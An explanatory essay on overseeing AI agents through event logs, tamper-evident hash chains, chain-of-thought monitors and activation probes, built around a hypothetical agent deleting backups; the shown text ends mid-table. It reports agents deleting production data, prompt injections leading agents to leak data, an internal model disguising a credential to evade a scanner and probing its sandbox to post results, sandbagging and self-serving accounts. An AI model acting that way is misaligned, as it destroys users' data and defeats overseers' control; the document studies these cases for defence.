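# Recording system events and inferring intent in the oversight of AI systems

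## What counts as an event, a behaviour and an intent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools over many steps. It can read files, run commands and send requests over a network, and it chooses each step based on the results so far. People can oversee agents in two broad ways. They can keep an event log (also called an audit log or audit trail), a chronological record of what a computer system did, so that others can later establish what happened. They can also use behavioural monitoring, which means watching patterns of activity to judge what the system is trying to do.

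Logging is ordinary practice in computer security, where staff have long watched for intruders and dishonest employees. AI agents differ in that many of them write out their reasoning in plain language before they act, and a person or a program can read it. This makes it easy to slip from saying what an agent did to saying what it wanted.

### One deletion, four explanations

A company runs an agent on one of its servers. The disk is nearly full, and an employee tells the agent to free some space. A few minutes later the nightly backups of the customer database are gone. The log holds this entry:

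```
2026-03-14 02:17:09 | agent-07 | rm -r /srv/archive/nightly | success
```

The entry gives the time, the account the command ran under, the command itself (`rm -r` deletes a folder and everything in it) and the result. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US standards agency, recommends these four fields and defines an event as "any action that happens on a computer system". This is a decent log entry, because anyone who trusts it knows what was deleted, when, and under which account.

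It leaves the reason open. At least four explanations fit:

- The employee, or a standing rule in the agent's setup, had told it that the nightly folder could go.
- The agent made a mistake. It took the folder for leftover copies that nobody needed.
- Someone had planted an instruction in a file on the disk, and the agent read the file and obeyed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
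- The agent wanted the backups gone, say because it had damaged the database earlier and a backup would have exposed the damage.

Each of these, if true, already includes the deletion, so each makes the log entry certain. Probability theory is blunt about such cases. For two explanations A and B and a piece of evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The odds of A over B after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. If it is equally probable under both, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. An investigator may still think a mistake is much more likely than a hostile aim, and may well be right, but that opinion comes from experience with other agents rather than from this line of the log.

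More log entries can help. If they also show that the agent opened a text file in the folder two seconds before the deletion, planted text becomes a more likely explanation, and the investigator can read the file unless it was deleted too.

Real deletions leave similar gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from October 2026, covers the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge*. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster TV4 investigated and instead blamed "the human factor". Nobody disputes that the edit is gone, but the two accounts differ on what was responsible. They may still be compatible, since giving an agent that much access is a human decision.

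### From event to purpose

An overseer infers an action from log entries, a pattern from actions, and a purpose from the pattern. Each inference needs an assumption that isn't in the entries.

When a person deletes a folder, the operating system may carry out thousands of small operations. Grouping these events into one action assumes that one agent caused them all. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this grouping automatically. It records both the messages between an agent and its underlying model and the activity of the operating system, then links the two streams by three clues: which program started which, whether an operation followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and whether the same file name, address or command appears in both.

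In one test, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, reading the server's list of user accounts and sending it to an outside machine. The monitoring software merged 521 events into 37, few enough for a person to read.

Zheng and colleagues' claim that their clues establish cause "definitively" seems too strong. Timing and name matching could easily mislead when two agents work on the same files in the same half-second, and some effects come long after their causes. *AgentLoupe* (2026), which presents a rival tool and so has a reason to stress the gap, gives the example of an attack through cron, the scheduler on Unix-like systems. The agent schedules a job, and cron later completes the attack by starting a program that connects to the attacker. Tools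 that record prompts and tool calls capture the scheduling but miss the later connection, which happens outside the agent's software. Tools that record system operations capture the connection, but neither kind of tool alone links it to the conversation that started the attack.

For a monitor, a behaviour is a regularity or a departure across many actions, and nobody can see a departure without some idea of what is normal. One example in the NIST handbook is a user who typically logs in at 9 a.m. and one morning appears at 4:30. Treating this as a departure assumes that the user's past, or the average colleague, is a fair standard of comparison, which is reasonable for a clerk but less so for an agent that gets a different task every day and has no usual hours. A poor standard can also cause a system to flag too many events. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin that summarises the handbook's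 chapter on logs, warns that administrators may then spend undue time reconstructing events and questioning staff.

The next step is to infer a purpose from a pattern. In another of the handbook's examples, a member of a personnel office prints far more records than the average user, which "could indicate the selling of personal data". The word "could" is appropriate because, to infer selling from printing, the manager has to assume that the employee intended to sell the data and that no ordinary reason, such as a paper-based review of old files, explains the volume.

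The same holds for the backups. Suppose agent-07 deleted three nightly backup folders in a month, each time shortly after it had altered the database. That looks like an agent covering its tracks, but the same pattern would appear if each alteration filled the disk with temporary copies and an employee then asked for more space.

### What "intent" means for a machine

As a working definition, the intent behind an action is the outcome the system chose it to achieve. If agent-07 deleted the folder to free up space, the loss of the backups was a side effect. But if it wanted to prevent anyone from restoring the database, the free space was the side effect, or a cover story. The definition doesn't require the agent to be conscious or to feel anything about backups.

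The idea behind it comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. One way is to trace the physics of the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. Another is to follow its program step by step, assuming that nothing breaks, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. A third is to work out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the computer has about the position. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it will do.

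Whether the computer *really* has beliefs and goals drops out of the question. The claim is only that ascribing them yields good predictions, and the choice to ascribe them is "pragmatic". (Dennett's capitalised "Intentional" covers belief, hope and fear as well as purpose. The working definition above takes only the narrower part, what a system acts *for*.)

An overseer should ascribe a goal to an agent only if the goal helps predict what the agent will do. For example, an agent that deletes backups to free space should stop once the disk has room, whereas an agent that wants the backups gone should also try to delete a second copy on another disk, even with space to spare. A tester can set up that situation and see which the agent does.

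An agent's goal is hard to infer from its action alone, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same action. An agent that deletes a folder of backups may want to free space and think the folder is junk, or it may know what the folder contains and want the backups gone. Dennett observes that when people's predictions about someone fail, they first revise what they suppose the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that the person is rational. Inferring an agent's goal therefore requires first establishing what information it had. An event log can help, because it may show whether the agent listed the folder's contents before deleting it.

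The other difficulty is that the stance assumes competence. Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious" because they fail wherever the design has a weakness. If a bug in the software around the model turned a request to list the folder into a command to delete it, there was no intent behind the deletion, but an investigator who looks for one may well infer one anyway.

### Written reasoning is also a record

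An agent's run usually leaves a transcript, which is the stored text of the instructions, the tool calls, the results, and the reasoning that the model wrote along the way. That written reasoning is called the chain of thought. Suppose the transcript of agent-07 contains this sentence, written four seconds before the deletion: "The nightly folder looks like old copies, so I can remove it."

The model's writing of this sentence at 02:17:05 is an event. It belongs in a log as much as the deletion does, and two people who distrust each other can check it. The claim that the agent believed the folder held old copies, and deleted it *because* of that belief, is an inference.

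The inference is fairly good. The sentence is more likely if the mistake explanation is true than if one of the others is, so the multiplier in the formula is now above 1. Its size depends on how closely the model's written reasoning follows whatever produced its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that misbehaving models often write out the cause explicitly, with sentences such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". It also warns that a chain of thought is an incomplete picture of the model's reasoning and may contain only the harmless-looking part.

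Accounts of what an agent did can easily become mixed with claims about what it intended. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for rental companies, in a single call to the firm's hosting provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was trying to fix a credentials problem in a test environment and acted without explicit instructions. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that it misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". When the PocketOS team confronted the agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and added, "you never asked me to delete anything".

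The transcript should show whether anyone gave a clean-up command, since that is a question about events. The agent did write the confession, but the confession is only weak evidence that the guess caused the deletion. The agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to people who wanted an account of a disaster, and a language model can compose a plausible account from the same transcript that everyone else can read. The guess may still have been the cause, but a sentence written before the deletion would be stronger evidence of that.

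Recording events and inferring intent differ more in the conclusions people draw than in the data they store. Both methods can use the same file. Recording events establishes what the model wrote and then ran, while inferring intent also involves judging what the model was trying to achieve. Storing such text has a precedent. The NIST handbook classed a record of every keystroke in a session, with the computer's responses, as a special kind of audit trail.

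A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally and scores them for a chosen property, such as deception. Somebody still has to interpret the score, even though a probe bypasses the model's own words and so may seem closer to the truth. A score of 0.93 at 02:17:08 is an event from which somebody might conclude that the agent was deceiving someone.

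Some of the technical literature blurs the line between recorded events and inferred intent. Zheng and colleagues call the recorded messages between agent and model the "intent stream". In their own test, that stream would have carried the user's request, the attacker's hidden instruction and the model's replies, so it held the words of at least two parties who wanted opposite things. In a further step, a second AI model distinguished the attack from ordinary work by reading the merged events and judging that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. That judgement may well have been right, but the recording alone did not contain it.

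### What different oversight tasks require

How much an overseer needs to know about events, behaviour and intent depends on the job. The NIST handbook lists four uses for audit trails: holding individuals accountable, reconstructing events, detecting intrusions and analysing problems. Most oversight of AI agents has similar uses, with a few complications.

Attribution, or establishing which agent, person or organisation an action came from, is one of them. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, an American guide for computers that hold classified or sensitive information, asks for enough detail to trace an event to the individual or process that acted or "on whose behalf the actions were taken". With a human clerk, these are often the same person. With agent-07, the process is the agent and the person it acts for is the employee, but if a planted instruction influenced the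 action, attribution should also include the third party who planted it.

Diagnosis requires the most information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, surrounding software), contextual factors (an unclear task, a planted instruction, a faulty tool) and cognitive errors (the agent misread something or chose badly). The paper treats these as parts of one causal chain, so the four explanations for the lost backups can overlap. For example, a planted instruction may succeed both because the software lacked a filter and because the agent misjudged whose instructions to follow. To test these explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

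| Task | Question about the backups | What the overseer needs to know | Does it take a finding of purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | What happened, and in what order? | The full sequence of events, with times and results | No |
| Attribution | Whose action was it? | Who or what used the account, who set the task, what outside text the agent read | Seldom |
| Compliance | Did the deletion break a rule? | The rule, the permissions in force, the relevant events | Only if the rule itself mentions purpose |
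| Early warning | Is harm on its way? | What the agent will probably do next | Often, though a flat ban on deleting backups needs none |
| Diagnosis of cause | Why did the agent delete them? | Its instructions, information, reasoning, tools and training | Yes, wherever a hostile aim is a live possibility |

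## The case for recording what happened

The first reason to keep event logs is that they are useful even when people disagree about intent. The company that lost its backups can use them to work out the order of events that night and check those events against its rules, while its staff still disagree about why agent-07 deleted the folder.

People can accept a log entry without agreeing on a theory of the machine's mind. One engineer may think that agent-07 only predicts text, and another may suspect it of scheming, but both can accept that the command ran at 02:17:09. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, define an event as an "observable occurrence", so people need to agree only on what was observed. If investigators must first settle whether a language model can want anything, they may never get to examine what happened to the backups.

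Outsiders can also check a log. A customer whose data is gone can compare the company's log entry with the storage system's records and see whether both show a deletion at the same time. If the company instead reports that its agent meant no harm, the customer's expert may read the same transcript and disagree, and the two sides may have no agreed way to settle the question.

The most practical advantage of recording events is that staff can re-examine them when the explanation changes. Suppose the company attributes the loss to a mistake, and three weeks later finds planted instructions on another server. If the log shows which files agent-07 read that night, staff can check those files for the same text. They can't do this if they kept only a monitor's verdict, such as "probable mistake, low risk". That verdict depended on the monitor and on what people suspected at the time, whereas a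 better monitor can reassess the recorded events later.

Explanations do change in practice. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which came to suspect a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Testing that suspicion requires a list of what changed.

Still, somebody has to choose what to record. This doesn't require a view on machine minds, but it does require guessing which questions people will ask later, and a wrong guess is hard to correct once the run is over.

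### What an entry should hold

Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which follows a NIST security control of that name, adds two things to the four fields of the one-line entry: where the event occurred, and what its source was. An agent's log needs more, because the agent acts for somebody else, may change whenever its model changes, and may take its orders from another agent. A fuller entry for the same deletion might look like this:

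```
event:       e-4471
time:        2026-03-14 02:17:09
agent:       agent-07, software 3.2, model version 2026-02-20
acting for:  M. Ruiz, operations
permission:  write access to /srv/archive; rule set 14; verdict: allow
approval:    none requested
proposed:    rm -r /srv/archive/nightly
executed:    rm -r /srv/archive/nightly
result:      success; 31 files removed
parent:      e-4402, task "free some space"
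```

The entry includes the model's version because the company can replace the model behind agent-07 without changing the agent's name. An investigator who wants to repeat the run needs the model that was in use that night. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for an agent logging system, also records fingerprints of the agent's program, its tools' code and any add-ons it had loaded.

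The "acting for" line identifies the person whose authority the agent was using. Without it, the action can be traced only to a service account. A typed name is weak evidence, though, since whoever controls the log can type any name. For human approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, and storing the prompt the approver saw. The prompt could matter a lot, because an employee who clicked "yes" to "Remove old files?" did not knowingly approve deleting the backups.

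The permission line shows whether an agent used access somebody had given it or got around a restriction. It includes the version of the rules because the company may tighten them the next morning, and an auditor needs the rules in force at 02:17.

The next item to record is the tool call, with its parameters. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the data that came back. The log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct the action from it. An entry reading "agent-07 ran a shell command" would have the same defect.

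The entry lists the proposed and executed commands separately, so an investigator could catch the software bug that turns a request to list a folder into a command to delete it. Bindschaedler and colleagues call the field for the proposed command "intent", but it contains only the tool's name and arguments. It records an event, as the other fields do, and gives no evidence of purpose beyond the command itself.

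The result recorded in a log entry should be what changed, not the agent's account of it. An agent may report that it tidied up some old copies, while the entry shows that it removed 31 files. A status of "success" is not enough either, because it means only that the command ran.

The log should record each file agent-07 reads in a separate entry, along with a hash of the file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If a suspicious text turns up on another machine, investigators can check whether the agent read exactly that text. They can't reconstruct a lost file from its hash, so someone still has to find a copy.

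Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared field queries with plain text search on synthetic agent logs. When they looked for decisions by a guardrail (a rule that checks an action before it runs), every entry the field query returned was relevant, compared with about one in 77 for text search. When they looked for delegations between agents, about one in 13 of the text search results was relevant.

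A company need not record everything. Scarfone and Souppaya warn that more log data is "not necessarily better", and ask organisations to decide, for each source, which events and details they must log and which they must not, because passwords and personal information can accidentally end up in logs. They also ask how the organisation will synchronise its clocks. If one server's clock runs three seconds fast, agent-07 may appear to have read a planted file after the deletion that the file was supposed to have caused. NIST still lists their guide as a draft, and the final version it would replace dates from 2006.

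### Following a task through several agents

The parent line becomes important once agents hand work to one another. Suppose Ruiz had given the job to a planning agent, which passed part of it on:

```
e-4402 | M. Ruiz  | asks agent-02 to free some space     | parent: none
e-4415 | agent-02 | asks agent-07 to clear old archives  | parent: e-4402
e-4471 | agent-07 | deletes /srv/archive/nightly         | parent: e-4415
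```

An investigator starts at the deletion and follows the parent numbers upwards, reaching an entry with no parent after two steps. The entries show that Ruiz asked for space and agent-02 turned this into a request to clear old archives. The investigator could not have learned this from agent-07's entry alone. Agent-07's apparent error may have started with the request it received.

If agent-02 belongs to another firm, that firm could later edit its log entry and deny having mentioned archives. Bindschaedler and colleagues guard against this by storing a hash of the request, as the requesting agent logged it, in the receiving agent's log, so an edited request would no longer match the hash.

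In practice such chains often break. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside add-on to get sensitive data from a service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, see the same gap in existing audit tools and propose that agents pass audit information along with the task. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common log format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. Both are drafts for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and neither is a standard yet. Until agents from different vendors share a format like this, many chains will probably stop at the edge of one company's systems.

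Even an unbroken chain shows only who asked whom. If agent-07 chose the folder because of a file it had read an hour earlier, no parent number points to that file. As Nian and colleagues put it, an investigator has to infer what each step relied on.

### Making later changes visible

The company that runs agent-07 also keeps the log, and it may later want to change the record of that night. A tamper-evident log lets others detect a changed entry, though it doesn't prevent the change.

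The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and a different text should give a different one. In a chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on the entire log.

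A toy version can be checked by hand. Computers store text as numbers, so let the four entries be 214, 350, 909 and 127, and let h_0 be 0. H multiplies the previous hash by seven, adds the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first hash is 214. For entry 2, 7 × 214 + 350 = 1,848, so the hash is 848.

| i | Event | e_i | h_i | h_i after someone replaces entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent-07 lists the nightly folder | 214 | 214 | 214 |
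| 2 | agent-07 opens notes.txt in that folder | 350 | 848 | 110 |
| 3 | agent-07 deletes the folder | 909 | 845 | 679 |
| 4 | agent-07 reports that the disk has room | 127 | 042 | 880 |

Suppose someone tries to hide that agent-07 opened notes.txt by replacing entry 2 with a harmless entry whose number is 612. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets hashes of 110, 679 and 880 for entries 2 to 4, where the log has 848, 845 and 042. The hashes for entries 3 and 4 differ even though those entries have not changed, because each hash depends on the one before it.

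A forger could easily get around the toy function by picking a replacement whose number is 1,350, because the hash would still be 848. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has publicly shown two texts with the same hash.

A better hash function doesn't help against a forger who controls the whole log. The forger can replace entry 2 and then write 110, 679 and 880 over the old hashes, which leaves a chain with no errors. It is even easier to cut entries off the end. If the forger removes entries 3 and 4, the remaining hashes, 214 and 848, are still correct, and nothing in the log shows the deletion. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI systems that design genomes, points out that the beginning of any valid chain is itself a valid chain.

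The remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. If the customer holds a note reading "four entries, 042", they can detect the rewritten chain because it ends in 880, and the shortened chain because it has two entries and ends in 848. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, either signs the latest hash at intervals or deposits it with a separate service. It suggests a deposit after every privileged action in high-risk settings, and one per mission in a low-risk simulator. The forger can still rewrite any entries made since the last deposit.

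Records of system events have to be kept outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own systems may offer evidence of tampering, but everyone else still has to trust the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one hash for each batch of events on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls. With 100 events to a batch, this cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, and the whole system added about 48 microseconds to each event. In tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. The mathematics more or less guarantees this detection rate once the published hash is safe, so the low cost is the more useful finding. The researchers recommend the blockchain only for parties who share no trusted intermediary, and think a hash chain on write-once storage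 is enough for internal audits.

The guarantee covers only entries that the recorder received before an attacker took over the machine, not events that never reached the recorder or false entries written afterwards.

### Can today's agents be audited?

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. By accountability they mean that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with a policy and who was responsible if it didn't. They set five conditions:

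- *Action recoverability.* The record contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them.
- *Lifecycle coverage.* It contains the retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers around those actions.
- *Policy checkability.* It has what an auditor needs to decide mechanically whether the system broke a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution.* It links each action back to the person or component that started it.
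- *Evidence integrity.* It has some protection against silent changes, on a scale that runs from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed.

Lifecycle coverage, which means recording every stage of an action, is easy to overlook. For example, an agent might try to send an email, have it blocked by a policy check, and rewrite the text, after which a human approves the second version. If the log holds only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether it was a normal message or an attempt to get around the check.

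Under policy checkability, a rule can have three verdicts: complied, violated and undecidable. If a rule forbids deleting backups without approval and the log has no approval field, no number of entries will show whether agent-07 broke the rule. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this and call it "not a deep result", but it is a good reason to work out the rules before designing the log. Their method applies only to rules that a machine can check, which excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

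Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. To assess the current situation, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most (64%) concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues use these security flaws as a proxy for poor auditability, reasoning that a system that fails basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible but indirect. The raw count should also be read with some caution. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automated sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design.

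The evidence that better records are practical is stronger. Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, allows each call, blocks it or passes it to a human. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model takes to reply. Aegis recorded the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain of delegation behind them.

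In the remaining test, Nian and colleagues examined what an auditor can do without logs. They had groups of four to six agents write text with a hidden statistical signal in their choice of words. An auditor with the key to that signal could attribute between 82% and 87% of the text units to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, although rival methods reached 4% at best. The method recovers some information about who wrote what, but it can't repair a falsified record or show whether anyone broke a rule.

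All of the tools come from the same research group, which acknowledges this and also that it has not yet fully audited any deployed system. The evidence therefore supports the claim that keeping good records takes few enough resources to be practical more than it supports any estimate of how many agents lack them.

Nian and colleagues agree that blocking harmful actions matters a great deal, but argue that it doesn't remove the need for records. Someone will still want to know why the system blocked an action, what an allowed action did, and who overrode a refusal. They add that the checkpoint that blocks a call is also the best place to record it, as Aegis does.

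This shows that a company can have both at little extra cost. It doesn't fully answer the sceptic's objection about which should take priority. A flat ban on deleting backups would have saved the customer database, which no log could have done. But somebody has to think of the ban beforehand, and people often learn which bans they need from records of earlier accidents.

### When investigators also want the reasoning

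Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder to log the action a model proposes but not the chain of thought that led to it. They argue that chains of thought vary in form between models and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to store them.

Ezell and colleagues, who write with incident investigators in mind, want much more recorded. By default, they want developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component in the system. For the model, developers should keep the prompts, any outside text it read, its reasoning and its actions, with times, version numbers and anonymised user identifiers. They should also log changes to each version. For tools, they should keep what the agent sent, what came back, how the agent obtained access, any errors, and the state of the tool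 before and after. Ezell and colleagues accept that storage costs and privacy limit how long anyone should hold these records.

One argument for recording an AI system's reasoning is that it helps to separate causes that look alike from outside. The main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public advisories describe what happened but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. Either failure would leak the data, but the two could need quite different fixes.

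Ezell and colleagues treat such causes as hypotheses to test against the logs, and say that their label "cognitive errors" does not imply a human-like mental state. A supporter of event logs can agree with them up to this point, because written reasoning is also an event.

Their list includes, for each tool call, a description of what the agent was "likely trying to achieve". Unlike the other items, this is somebody's interpretation. It may well be useful, but it should state who made it and when, and be kept separate from the recorded events so that later readers don't mistake it for one of them.

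The same mixture appears in international guidance. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and agreed on research priorities for AI safety, with a companion set of ten principles for managing agents. One principle, auditability, is that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Under this principle, developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should protect those logs against tampering, and when several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent.

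Under the Singapore guidance, the log should also capture how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. A log can record the information and the decisions, but someone has to infer how the information affected the decisions.

### What the log settles about the backups

With entries like these, the company can do most of the first morning's urgent work. It can list the 31 missing files and find out what else agent-07 touched. It can establish that the agent was working for Ruiz, that the rules allowed the deletion, and that nobody approved it. If company policy required approval, the company has found both a violation and a faulty rule set. It can also give the record to a regulator who later asks for it.

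The log also helps explain the loss. If Ruiz or a standing rule had named the nightly folder, the instruction should appear in the task or in the agent's setup. If it appears in neither, and the log is complete, then neither of them named it. Entry 2 shows that agent-07 opened notes.txt, and a matching copy from another machine would show whether the file contained planted instructions or was, say, an ordinary list of disk sizes.

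The remaining explanations are that the agent made a mistake or that it wanted to get rid of the backups. Entry 1 helps a little, because it shows that agent-07 listed the folder and so had seen names such as `customers-2026-03-13.sql` eight minutes, or eight seconds, before it acted. But a careless agent could still take that file for a leftover copy, and a hostile one would leave the same four entries. The company might respond to a mistake with clearer folder names and a ban on deleting backups, whereas hostility would be a reason to shut down every copy of the agent.

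## The case for inferring what the system is trying to do

Supporters of behavioural monitoring point out that the log doesn't show whether agent-07 was careless or hostile. They also object that a log is most useful after the backups are gone, whereas an agent's plan may be visible before the agent acts on it.

### When every event is permitted

Rules about single events work well when one event does the harm, but badly when the harm lies in the purpose behind ordinary steps. Suppose the company wants agent-07 to repair databases without supervision, and first tests it on ten broken ones. It fails six times. The log holds every command it tried, and none breaks a rule. The agent may have been unable to do the work, or it may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the most capable model OpenAI has broadly released,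 gives sandbagging as a case where a monitor that sees only actions could hardly tell inability from sandbagging.

A sequence of actions can also be worse than any single action in it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. While solving a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to get them from the server that graded the work. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner could no longer detect it. A reviewer who saw only the last step, without knowing what had just been blocked, might have let it pass. But the model's purpose was easy to find, because it wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

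Some actions leave little time to intervene. Agent-07's command finished almost at once, and PocketOS lost its database in a single call. Bans help only where somebody has foreseen the danger. The same long-running model had instructions to post some results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But it also read a public benchmark's instructions, which told participants to submit results on GitHub, and it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment that should have kept it off the outside network) so that it could submit them there. Nobody had written a rule about that hole, presumably because nobody knew of it, but a monitor could have noticed within the hour that the agent was probing the sandbox for weaknesses.

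### Why a plan may be readable

All this assumes that the plan shows up somewhere. Korbak and colleagues argue that for hard tasks it has to. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text up through a fixed stack of layers and never back down. To use a result from the top layers as the starting point for more work, the model has to write it out as text and read it in again. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written chain of thought, much as a person doing a long sum eventually needs paper. If serious harm takes a lot of planning, some of that planning should appear in the text.

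Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency useful but less dependable, because training could remove it.

The argument from necessity also has gaps, which the paper acknowledges. Besides leaving out the incriminating part of its reasoning, a model could in principle use words in a private sense that people can't decode, although what it learned from human text makes this less likely. It is also unclear whether the worst harms all require difficult reasoning. Deleting a folder doesn't, so agent-07 could have done it without writing out any reasoning.

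### How a monitor turns a transcript into an alert

A language-model monitor receives written instructions describing the behaviour to look for, along with the agent's task and part of the transcript. It returns a score, and a simple program raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

An action-only monitor gets the tool calls, their results and the agent's outputs. A chain-of-thought monitor, in the sense used here, gets the reasoning as well. Suppose the company asks a monitor to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that agent-07 is working against the employee who gave it the task. The monitor reads the run up to the moment when the agent proposes the deletion. With invented scores, the results might be:

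| What the monitor reads | Score | Alert if the threshold is 60? | Alert if it is 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actions only | 40 | No | Yes |
| The actions, and "The nightly folder looks like old copies, so I can remove it" | 25 | No | No |
| The actions, and "A restore would expose what I did to the orders table" | 95 | Yes | Yes |

The action-only monitor gives a score of 40 whether the agent is careless or hostile, because it reads the same text either way. Lowering the threshold would catch the hostile agent, but it would also stop the careless one and probably many harmless clean-ups. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning can tell the two agents apart, so it can use one threshold that catches the hostile agent and lets the clean-ups proceed.

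To choose a threshold, the company could run the monitor on old transcripts it knows are harmless. If 2 in 100 of them score above 60, then a threshold of 60 has a false positive rate of 2%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful if the software can easily ask the agent for another attempt. Alerts need to be right more often if each one wakes an engineer at night.

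In the middle row of the table, the agent is about to delete the backups, and reading its reasoning lowered the score because the agent meant no harm. This should worry the company, because a monitor that looks only for hostile aims will miss disasters that an agent causes unintentionally.

OpenAI's monitor for coding agents avoids this by grading severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Careless deletion can qualify for level 3. Only level 4 requires the monitor to judge that the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

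### Reading the model's internal activity

An activation probe doesn't need the model to write anything incriminating. As a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Call one such list a. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

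A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Large positive totals give scores near 1, and large negative ones give scores near 0.

The weights come from labelled examples. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect passages labelled for the property they care about, run the model over each one, and save its activity at one layer, often at the last piece of text. They then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that bring the scores closest to the labels. Finally, they test the probe on examples that were not used to find the weights. Tillman and Mossing held back a fifth of their data for this.

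Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose researchers have four labelled examples, with 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest:

| What the agent does | Activity a | Label | Score at the start | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents test results | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Hides a failed command | (3, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reports real test results | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
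| Admits a failed command | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

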